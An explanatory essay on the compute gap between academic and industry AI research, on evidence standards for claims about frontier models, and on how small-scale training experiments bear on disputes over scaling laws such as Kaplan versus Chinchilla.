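# What academic research without frontier compute can establish about frontier AI systems

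## How far behind the frontier are university and nonprofit researchers?

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date, together with the tools and settings it runs with. A handful of companies build nearly all of these systems, using more computing power than any university owns. Researchers at universities and nonprofit institutes also study them, mostly with one to a few dozen processors. There is a long-running dispute over what this compute-poor research can establish about the largest models.

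### How developers make a language model

Most frontier systems are built around a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the parameters in stages. During pretraining, the first and normally the largest stage, they feed the model a huge general collection of text, measure its error in predicting each next token (the loss), and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Leading models go through tens of trillions of tokens this way, over periods that can exceed 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In post-training, developers continue training the model on smaller, more carefully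 chosen material, such as example answers from people or problems with checkable solutions, until it behaves like an assistant. Running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, is called inference.

A training run is one complete training of a model. Before it starts, researchers must choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the model's parameters. A poor choice can ruin the run, and finding good ones usually takes many tries. The run also needs a seed, a number the software uses to randomly set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models, so a researcher who compares two methods with one run of each cannot tell a small real difference from luck.

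Once a model is ready, its developer may sell access to it through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs while the weights stay on the company's servers. Or the developer may publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then download it, examine its internals and train it further.

### The gap in compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The chips that do the work are GPUs, which perform very many operations in parallel, and Nvidia's H100 has become the common yardstick for them. Four quantities give the compute of a training run:

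compute in FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second of one GPU × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips deliver. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same relation in reverse to convert FLOP into dollars. They use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed, and assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining.

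A university group that ran four H100 GPUs for 150 days at 40% utilization, slightly better than Denain and Wu assume for companies, would perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP (4 GPUs × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 12,960,000 seconds). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the most widely used database of training runs, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24,000 times as much, and the four GPUs would need about 10,000 years to match it. The group's 14,400 GPU-hours would cost roughly $29,000 to rent at $2 an hour, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train.

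These figures for Grok 4 are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated them from xAI's public statements, which it calls vague, and from what it knew about the preceding model, Grok 3. It estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which is 17,000 times the group's total rather than 24,000 times. The two Epoch figures together imply that xAI's chips ran at well over 40% of peak. Either way, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and no plausible correction to the utilisation changes that.

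The gap has probably widened since. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released more than a year earlier, as the largest *known* run, but the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that trend held, the largest runs of 2026 are beyond 10²⁷ FLOP and the ratio is past 100,000. Cheaper chips help universities only a little. The same page reports that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so a laboratory with a fixed budget falls behind the trend by a factor of more than three every year.

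### What academics have to work with

Few academics could run four H100s for 150 days without a break. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a project of their own. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while those with more access could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% could use H100s, 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines, and 41% said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. The percentages are rough because the team recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. They are also old by now, although *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for the Computing Community Consortium, still relies on this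 survey for the academic side of its comparison with industry.

Khandelwal and colleagues then worked out what such hardware can train. For each pairing of a known model with a set of GPUs, they timed a few training steps on random data with different combinations of software optimisations, then used the fastest to estimate the time for a full training run. Pythia-1B, a research model with one billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. They estimated that four A100s (the generation of chip before the H100) would take 18 days with the best optimisations and 41 with default settings.

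| Model | 4 RTX 3090 | 4 A100 | 8 A100 | 8 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

These figures are all extrapolated from a handful of steps, so they leave out delays from crashes and queues. Each entry covers one run. Comparing two training methods with three seeds each requires six runs, or 108 days on four A100s even for the smallest model in the table. The largest models with published sizes have around a trillion parameters, roughly 150 times as many as the biggest Pythia here.

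A second survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), searched 34,828 papers that eight leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. It found 5,889 about foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), used the language model GPT-4o mini to extract their hardware details, and collected answers from 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46 and the standard deviation was 933. Projects lasted a mean of 161 days and a median of 123, including time not spent on computing.

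The sample behind the median of four GPUs mixes company papers with academic ones, and only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. In the 140 cases where the team could compare a paper with its author's own answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated and 15% had used fewer, partly because some experiments were left out of the papers. Four is therefore probably an underestimate for published work, though only a very large error would matter beside a factor of 24,000. The kinds of work in the sample may be more informative. Academics have largely moved to the stages they have enough compute for. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, while 36% dealt with post-training and 49% with inference, and the models that appeared most often were Meta's open-weight Llama family.

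### Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments

The comparison so far, between a university project and the final training run that produces a company's released model, understates the gap, because companies use most of their research compute on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. They made the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

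The OpenAI figure rests on investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company spread part of the cost over. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one poorly documented model, Hailuo 02, and drops to about 12% without the Hailuo family. These are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, final training also took a small share of the compute at Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory in Paris where researchers could count their own runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an audit of the compute behind Kyutai's speech model Moshi, attributes 71% of the total to architecture design and hyperparameter tuning, almost 14% to debugging and failed runs, and less than 4% to training the final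 models.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, attributes this trial and error to companies wanting to be sure they have the algorithm right before they commit to a long and expensive pretraining run. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to experiment less because they could copy what works, but those companies still seem to need experiments of their own. MiniMax fits the expectation and Z.ai does not, and a sample of three companies is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

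Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (the median estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million). Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development. Half of the year-end stock would be enough to give four H100s each to about 200,000 projects.

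### Access and information are separate shortages

Academic AI researchers can lack compute, access to closed models, or information about how developers trained those models, and complaints about academic research often conflate these shortages. More money could fix a shortage of compute, at least in principle, but it cannot buy the weights of a model whose owner sells only API access. A university with ten thousand GPUs would still not know what data went into that model. A doctoral student with no GPU can test a closed frontier model through its API for the price of the queries. She can also download the parameters of an open-weight model, but they may come with no information about how it was trained.

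How far university and nonprofit researchers are behind the frontier depends mostly on companies, which now build nearly all the important models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the *AI Index Report 2026*, industry built 87, academia built one, the two built five together, and other organizations built two. Academia led the yearly count until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art results or heavy citation, so the list is incomplete and would seldom include a modest academic model built to answer a scientific question. It is still a good enough measure of who makes frontier systems.

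For 45 of the 95 models, the developers offered access through an API. The rest include models with downloadable weights, under various licences, and some that their developers did not release. Developers shared information less often than access. They released no training code for 80 models and published it as open source for four. Several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times, so outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI based its estimate of the compute used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet on little more than a remark from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Few of the academic papers in Hao and colleagues' sample disclosed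 their GPUs either.

### Three positions

Some people think academics should leave questions about training to those who can test the answers at scale. Methods that work best on a small model may not work best on a large one, so experiments at 10²² FLOP can mislead the field. Others think that universities keep real advantages in theory, in careful measurement and in proposing hypotheses that a company under commercial pressure would not get round to. Allen and Taufer say that academics have often responded to scarcity with ideas that later scale. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching images with text. People credited its success to its contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together, until controlled experiments in 2023 showed that the loss mattered less than they had thought. (The researchers who ran those experiments worked at Google,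 so the case is better evidence for controlled comparison than for universities.) A third view is that governments and companies should relieve the shortages through shared public computing and wider access to closed models. Stanford HAI's 2024 brief called for continued public investment on the ground that no university could build a system on a par with industry's. Many people hold the last two views together. The first is harder to combine with them, because if small experiments do mislead, a pooled cluster that is still a hundred times too small may only produce more expensive mistakes.

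## What would count as decisive evidence about a frontier system?

People who disagree about what academic research can establish often have different claims in mind. A doctoral student could find out in an afternoon whether a frontier model can solve a cryptic crossword. To find out whether it can do so because its developer trained it on puzzle books, somebody might have to train the model again without them. It helps to have a standard for evidence and a list of the claims people make before asking what research without frontier compute can settle.

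### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that, at a minimum, researchers have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. Data that agree with the claim count for little if the method would have produced agreement anyway. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) calls a test severe if the data agree with the claim and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Decisive evidence for a claim is then a result that meets both conditions.

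Her opening example is a set of trials at Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for chemotherapy tailored to each of them. A model that Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had built from tumour data chose the drugs. Researchers normally check such a model by holding back some samples while building it and then testing how well it predicts them. According to a student's complaint that came to light in 2014, the team had dropped more than half of the original samples and kept those that fit best, so the check would have gone well whether or not the model worked. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at a different cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the samples used to build the model separate from those used to test it, and found that the predictions were no better than chance.

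A claim can be probable and still poorly tested. Long before physicists had tested well for the Higgs particle, around 2012, they thought it probably existed. Similarly, AI companies' statements about their models may well be true even when outsiders have seen no test of those statements, since the companies know far more about the models than anyone else.

Some Bayesian statisticians reject the whole approach because they think evidence depends only on how probable the data are under one hypothesis compared with another, so the severity of the test no longer matters once the data are in. Mayo answers with an example her critics had used. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the comparison favours "90% of swans are white" infinitely strongly, although nobody has checked whether the share is 90%, 50% or 30%. Similarly, an AI model's score can refute "the model has learned nothing"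 without establishing any particular account of what it has learned. Mayo limits her objection to tests that compare two hypotheses and leave out other possibilities. In practice the camps would often agree, since a Bayesian who knows that a developer published the best of twenty results can allow for that.

### Internal and external validity

Severity concerns how hard a test was. Researchers also need to say which conclusion they tested, and most of the vocabulary for that comes from social science. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe both, so an experiment needs a good way to approximate what would have happened without the treatment, such as a similar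 untreated group.

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the observed difference. External validity concerns whether the same cause would have the same effect with other people, settings, treatments or measures. Shadish and colleagues add statistical conclusion validity (whether the difference is reliable and how large it is) and construct validity (whether what was measured represents what the conclusion is about). They apply all four to inferences, not experiments. For example, the horse Clever Hans tapped out correct answers to arithmetic problems, but he was picking up cues from the people watching him, so it was wrong to infer that he could do arithmetic.

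With little compute, a research group can train a small model with and without some ingredient, holding everything else fixed, and reach an internally valid conclusion about small models. However careful these experiments are, they can't show whether the conclusion has external validity, that is, whether it also holds for a model ten thousand times larger.

### Six kinds of claim

The table sorts claims about frontier systems by what it would take to settle them. The examples are invented, and M stands for a frontier model.

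| Kind of claim | Least evidence that would settle it | Does it require training a model? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: this model can do Y, or does it | One verified success, under conditions that rule out luck, copying and human help | No | M can solve a cryptic crossword |
| Rate: it does Y this often | Reliable grading of a random sample from a stated set of cases, with the settings stated | No | M solves 30% of newspaper cryptics |
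| Trend: the capability grows at this pace | The same test, given in the same way to models from several dates, and a forecast that holds for a later model | No | The best model's share of solved cryptics rises by ten points a year |
| Cause: this training ingredient produces Y at frontier scale | Runs at frontier scale with and without the ingredient, otherwise alike, and enough of them to rule out chance | Yes, at frontier scale | Puzzle books in the training data are why M solves cryptics |
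| Absence: no frontier model can or will do Y | A proof. Testing alone can only support a weaker claim, about how rarely Y happens under stated conditions | No | No frontier model can compose a cryptic fit to print |
| Flaw: a published analysis does not support its conclusion | The data or method, and a demonstration that the conclusion does not follow from it | Usually not | The paper behind the 30% figure counted puzzles with solutions already online |

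The same experiment can severely test one of these claims and provide no evidence for another. Suppose a tester gives M the same unpublished cryptic crossword 500 times, varying the instructions, and M completes the grid once. Nobody fills a whole grid by luck, and M cannot have seen the solution, so the existence claim has passed a severe test despite the 499 failures. But that one success is not evidence of M's typical performance. To estimate a success rate, the tester would have to draw puzzles at random and count every attempt. If M solved 120 of 400, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way.

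Rates also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, reasoning settings and software a tester uses to draw out what a model can do. A low rate may show only that the tester did this badly, whereas a verified success stands even if the elicitation was clumsy. Elicitation affects trends too, because if testers give newer models better tools than they gave older ones, the trend reflects the better tools as well as any improvement in the models. Researchers also use trends to predict what future models will do, and the best test of such a forecast is to publish it before the next model comes out.

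Absence claims do badly on this standard, because a weak search is also likely to find nothing. They also go out of date. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, traced later citations of a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading-comprehension test. The best system they studied dropped from a score of 81 to 39. Researchers were still citing the result years later as a weakness of current systems, although a 2019 model scored 69 on the same distracting passages. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained language models from a 2021 conference, and none had studied a model released after summer 2019. Each of these papers may have been right about the model it tested, but readers were wrong to treat that model's failure as a failure of models in general.

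A claim that a paper is flawed concerns whether its evidence supports its conclusion, so the claim can be right even if the conclusion is true. If the paper on crosswords counted puzzles with published solutions, M might still solve 30% of new ones, but the paper would not have shown it. The critic usually needs only the data and a modest computer. But if the flaw is in a training experiment, such as a badly set up rival method, the critic may have to repeat the training to show that it mattered.

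### Why one cheap counterexample is enough

Universal claims are common in AI, often in the form "a model needs X to do Y". A single model that does Y without X refutes such a claim, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. For example, a ten-million-parameter model trained on one GPU would refute the claim that no language model with fewer than a billion parameters can learn to add three-digit numbers, provided that the model really does add.

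Shadish and colleagues take the point from the philosopher Karl Popper, along with two reservations from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. First, people can respecify a refuted claim, for instance by saying that they only meant models trained on general text. Second, the measurement behind the counterexample may be wrong. For example, the ten-million-parameter model might have memorised its test questions. So the counterexample has to fall within the scope of the claim and pass a severe test too. It can also force the claimant to state that scope, which is often useful in itself.

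The history of stomach ulcers, which Shadish and colleagues also tell, shows how much easier it is to refute a universal claim than to establish a cause. Doctors assumed that no organism could survive in the acid of the stomach. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria living in the stomachs of ulcer patients, which was enough to refute the assumption. A consensus conference of the US National Institutes of Health did not conclude until 1994 that the bacteria were the main cause of most peptic ulcers.

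### Why causes are the hardest

For causal claims about training, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity of interest as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls, including architecture, data and seeds. The change under study is a, such as adding puzzle books, and y is the outcome. E is the average over random variation, and ∅ means leaving the recipe alone. The formula requires two models, and a finished frontier model provides one of them. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, two such runs would cost nearly $1 billion, and the difference between a single pair could still be due to the seeds. Even companies seldom pay for this, and they too usually infer an ingredient's effect on their largest model from experiments on smaller ones.

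An experiment can only test causes that somebody is able to vary. Just as social scientists cannot change a person's age, outsiders cannot change a finished model's pretraining data. They can change its instructions or tools, so causal claims about those are easy to test. They can also train an open-weight model a little further, which is called fine-tuning, as a stand-in for changing its pretraining, but this may have different effects. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where fine-tuning a model repeatedly on private documents makes it leak more than training on them once, early in pretraining.

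König and colleagues examine three ways to avoid the cost of the full experiment, each of which relies on an assumption instead. Researchers can train smaller models and extrapolate. The Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but it could confirm the prediction only by training the large model too. Researchers can also compare existing models. Newer ones reach a given benchmark score with much less compute than older ones, which might be due to better architectures or to training data increasingly tuned to the benchmarks. Both changed over the same years, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Finally, researchers can make many small comparisons inside one training run, for example by randomly including some documents and leaving out others, then checking which ones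 the model has memorised. This works well for questions about individual documents, but it assumes that training on one document does not affect how the model treats the others, which is doubtful when all of them change the same parameters.

### When a small model contradicts a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory announces that a new optimiser (the rule that uses measured errors to update a model's parameters) made its trillion-parameter model better than the standard optimiser would have. A university group then trains 50-million-parameter models with each optimiser, and the new one does worse. Which claim does this result weaken?

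The two claims are compatible as they stand, because the ranking of optimisers can change with model size, tuning or training budget. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) gives this as a reason for caution about its own results, which come from models of about 51.5 million parameters with two seeds each. It does not extend those results to larger scales.

The group should first make sure that its result is true even of small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small experiments have been unreliable mainly because of poor tuning. The team, from New York University and Meta, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four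 random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. If the university group tried only four settings per optimiser, its result may reflect luck in tuning. Similarly, in medicine, other laboratories could not reproduce the effect of the cancer drug endostatin, even with samples from the laboratory that discovered it, until their scientists went there to learn how to store, handle and inject it.

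If the group tuned both optimisers thoroughly and the result still holds, it refutes the general claim that the new optimiser is better for training language models. It does not refute the laboratory's narrower claim that the optimiser improved its own model. But if the laboratory published no comparison, that claim is as poorly tested as before, and the small experiment gives readers a modest reason to ask for one. The university group would overreach in the same way if it announced that the new optimiser harms language models, and a sound comparison from the laboratory would refute that. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a 135-million-parameter model trained on a single GPU, avoids this mistake. It reports that a form of post-training that rewards verifiably correct answers failed on that model, and states that this does not imply failure for every model of the same size or every way of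 designing the rewards.

Outsiders can challenge the laboratory's evidence more easily if it supported its claim about the optimiser with published experiments at several model sizes. They can repeat the smallest experiments without training a large model. If they tune equally well and get a different result, they have found a problem in the evidence for the claim about the large model, although the claim could still be true.

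The group could also train at several sizes to see whether the gap shrinks or grows. Lourie and colleagues did this to compare placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a manageable range, and found that one arrangement, pre-normalisation, works better as models grow. If the new optimiser's disadvantage shrank with every increase in size, the small experiments would favour the laboratory, but if it grew, the laboratory would need to explain why. Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about small experiments, but they warn that numerical extrapolation compounds small errors, and König and colleagues hold that only further experiments at a larger scale can confirm that a result carries over.

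## Do small training experiments mislead about large models?

People who distrust small training experiments often point to a disagreement about how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. A team mostly at OpenAI in 2020 and a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022 gave nearly opposite answers. Both teams based their advice on experiments with models much smaller than the ones it was meant for. The 2020 answer influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and DeepMind's team concluded that these models had been trained on far too little text.

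### Two scaling laws with opposite advice

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. To get one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final loss of each, and fit a curve through the results. They can then read off the loss to expect from a model that nobody has trained yet. The DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the most widely used form:

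L(p, d) = e + a/pⁱ + b/dᵏ

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens of training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The term a/pⁱ is the extra loss from having too small a model, and b/dᵏ is the extra loss from training on too little text. The exponents i and k determine how fast these terms shrink as p and d grow. Hoffmann's team estimated i at about 0.34, so making a model ten times larger cuts a/pⁱ by a little over half. With all of their constants, a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text should reach a loss of 1.69 + 0.36 + 0.48 = 2.53, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%.

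Training compute is roughly C = 6pd, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore add parameters only by training on less text. L is lowest for a given C when i × a/pⁱ equals k × b/dᵏ. As the budget grows, the best p grows as C to the power k/(i + k), and the best d as C to the power i/(i + k). If i and k are equal, both powers are one half, and developers should increase model size and text at the same rate.

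*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used a different formula, with no constant e, and found that the best model size grows as compute C to the power 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for text. By that rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that both powers are about one half, so the same developer should increase each tenfold. To test this on a large model, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, but on four times as much text. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

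### How small models gave the wrong answer

Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's team had made a mistake by not adjusting the learning rate schedule to the amount of text in each run. Two later studies, both using fairly small models, found other causes.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The table is a tiny share of a large model, so omitting it makes little difference there. But Pearce and Song calculate that the table is as large as the rest of the model when the rest has about 10 million parameters, and Kaplan's smallest model had only 768 parameters outside the table.

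To check this explanation, they used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range and then counted the parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent for model size was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which of two published sets of constants they used. They also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. These models saw only 16 tokens of context at a time, so they are better evidence for the counting argument than for how realistic training behaves.

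*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 900 training runs on models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The study began by imitating Kaplan's setup and then corrected one choice at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size after each step on the study's two text datasets. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last drops the learning rate decay.

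| Step | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the model's final layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning rate decay to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after it. Porian's team reproduced the corrected value too, at 0.72.)

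The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same long warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. The ideal amount of training for small models was often less than that, so they needed extra text just to finish the warmup. This made text look much more valuable at small compute budgets than at larger ones, so the best model size seemed to grow faster than it does. Similarly, a batch size of about half a million tokens per update limited the smallest models to a few hundred updates. The learning rate decay that Hoffmann's team had blamed turned out to matter little.

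These choices did far more harm to small models than to large ones. Leaving out the final layer understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and by about 90% for the smallest, and the corrections to warmup and tuning greatly reduced the loss of small models but hardly changed that of larger ones. The sceptics are right about that. However, the people misled were at one of the best-funded laboratories, and Porian's team, mainly from Tel Aviv University and the University of Washington, recovered the later, accepted answer by changing these choices, using models smaller than Kaplan's largest. But the team already knew which number they were trying to explain, and a group working on an open question would not know when to stop correcting.

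The accepted Chinchilla scaling results have held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts of Hoffmann's models and found that the main results survived even sizeable errors (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*).

### Most published improvements fail a re-test

Academic researchers more often ask whether some change to a model's design makes it better. Nearly all language models use the Transformer architecture, and researchers have published many modifications of it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google re-implemented several dozen of these in a single codebase. They compared each with a standard 223-million-parameter model, using the same hyperparameters throughout and keeping either the parameter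 count or the number of operations roughly constant. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

Most of the modifications did not meaningfully help. Those that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function (a simple operation inside each layer), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes their inventors had developed in the same codebase. Narang's team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

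This is good evidence that published improvements are unreliable, but it is little evidence about the effect of model size. The modifications failed in someone else's code, on a model small enough for a university group to train. An improvement that depends on its inventor's implementation would presumably fail in a trillion-parameter model too, but the failure had already appeared in this much cheaper experiment. The team also kept the hyperparameters fixed to find changes that help without special tuning, so they may have rejected some that need it.

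Two of the small changes that helped were the SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalisation, a simpler kind of normalisation layer. Meta later used both in its Llama models, which reached 405 billion parameters in the third generation. That does not prove that either change helps at that size, but a test on a 223-million-parameter model did identify changes that later developers chose to use.

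### Laws fitted to models under 100 million parameters

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 13 included training any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Only 19 had published analysis code, and barely half described their curve-fitting method. There was no agreement on how far a scaling law can be extended beyond the data.

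The team also fitted scaling laws to three sets of results: those from its own models (12 million to 1 billion parameters), Porian's, and a reconstruction of Hoffmann's. When the team kept only models with up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted substantially. The predictions also changed with the ratios used in the runs. Hoffmann's work had led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. For large compute budgets, fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter predicted a best ratio below 18, while fits to runs with at least 22 predicted one above 22. The predictions for large models therefore depended partly on which runs the researchers included.

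A related problem arises if every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Model size and the amount of text then always rise together, and the fit can hardly separate the loss due to a small model from that due to too little text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that laws fitted to such runs did worse at predicting runs with other ratios. On average, Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in the loss of those other runs, and Kaplan's explained only 50%.

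Li's team also found that the best learning rate for their 12-million-parameter models was four times the best one for their billion-parameter models, and that using a single rate for all sizes changed the resulting law dramatically. When they tried to fit Kaplan's formula, they kept getting the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suggest that Kaplan's team published too little about their procedure for anyone to repeat it. Li's team had no frontier models to check against, so their results don't show how accurately a law fitted to small models describes frontier models. But the results are a reason not to put much trust in such a law if its makers trained only tiny models and left out the details of their procedure.

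### The reply: tune the small models properly

Lourie and colleagues agree that scaling laws from small models have been unreliable, but they attribute this to inadequate tuning. Good hyperparameter settings are rarer for small models, so a researcher who tries only a handful of settings at each size will often miss the good ones for the small models. The measured losses of those models are then too high, which gives the fitted curve the wrong shape.

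To test this, the team fitted Hoffmann's formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 and 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and length of warmup. With four settings per size they could see no scaling law. With 16 the results were still too noisy to fit, and with 64 the law was visible but predicted poorly. With 256 it predicted the larger models accurately.

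The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Running 256 settings at each of the four sizes used for fitting would then take about a third as much compute as a single billion-parameter run.

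Other choices mattered less to whether a law appeared. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result because Lourie's team measured how well a law predicts loss, while Pearce and Song measured how it would divide a budget between model size and training text. A law can predict loss well and still divide the budget badly. Learning rate decay also affected the two measures differently. It cut prediction error on the test models by 98% in Lourie's experiments but had little effect on the division of the budget in Porian's.

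The smallest models are also unusual. In the standard design that Lourie's team used for them, the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, holds over 90% of the parameters. At 268 million parameters, it holds about a fifth. The law's success across that range is impressive because the models at its two ends are built so differently. But the test model was only eight times larger than the largest model in the fit, and a trillion-parameter model is nearly 4,000 times larger than the test model.

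Three of the four authors are affiliated with Meta, one of them jointly with New York University, whose cluster provided part of the compute. The study is therefore not purely academic research, though little in its method requires a company's resources.

### A test on a settled question

Lourie's team then applied their approach to the placement of normalisation layers. The original 2017 Transformer normalised the numbers after each block of computation (post-norm). In 2018, other researchers moved this step before the block (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The field settled on pre-norm only in 2020, after a theoretical paper showed that it improves the start of training.

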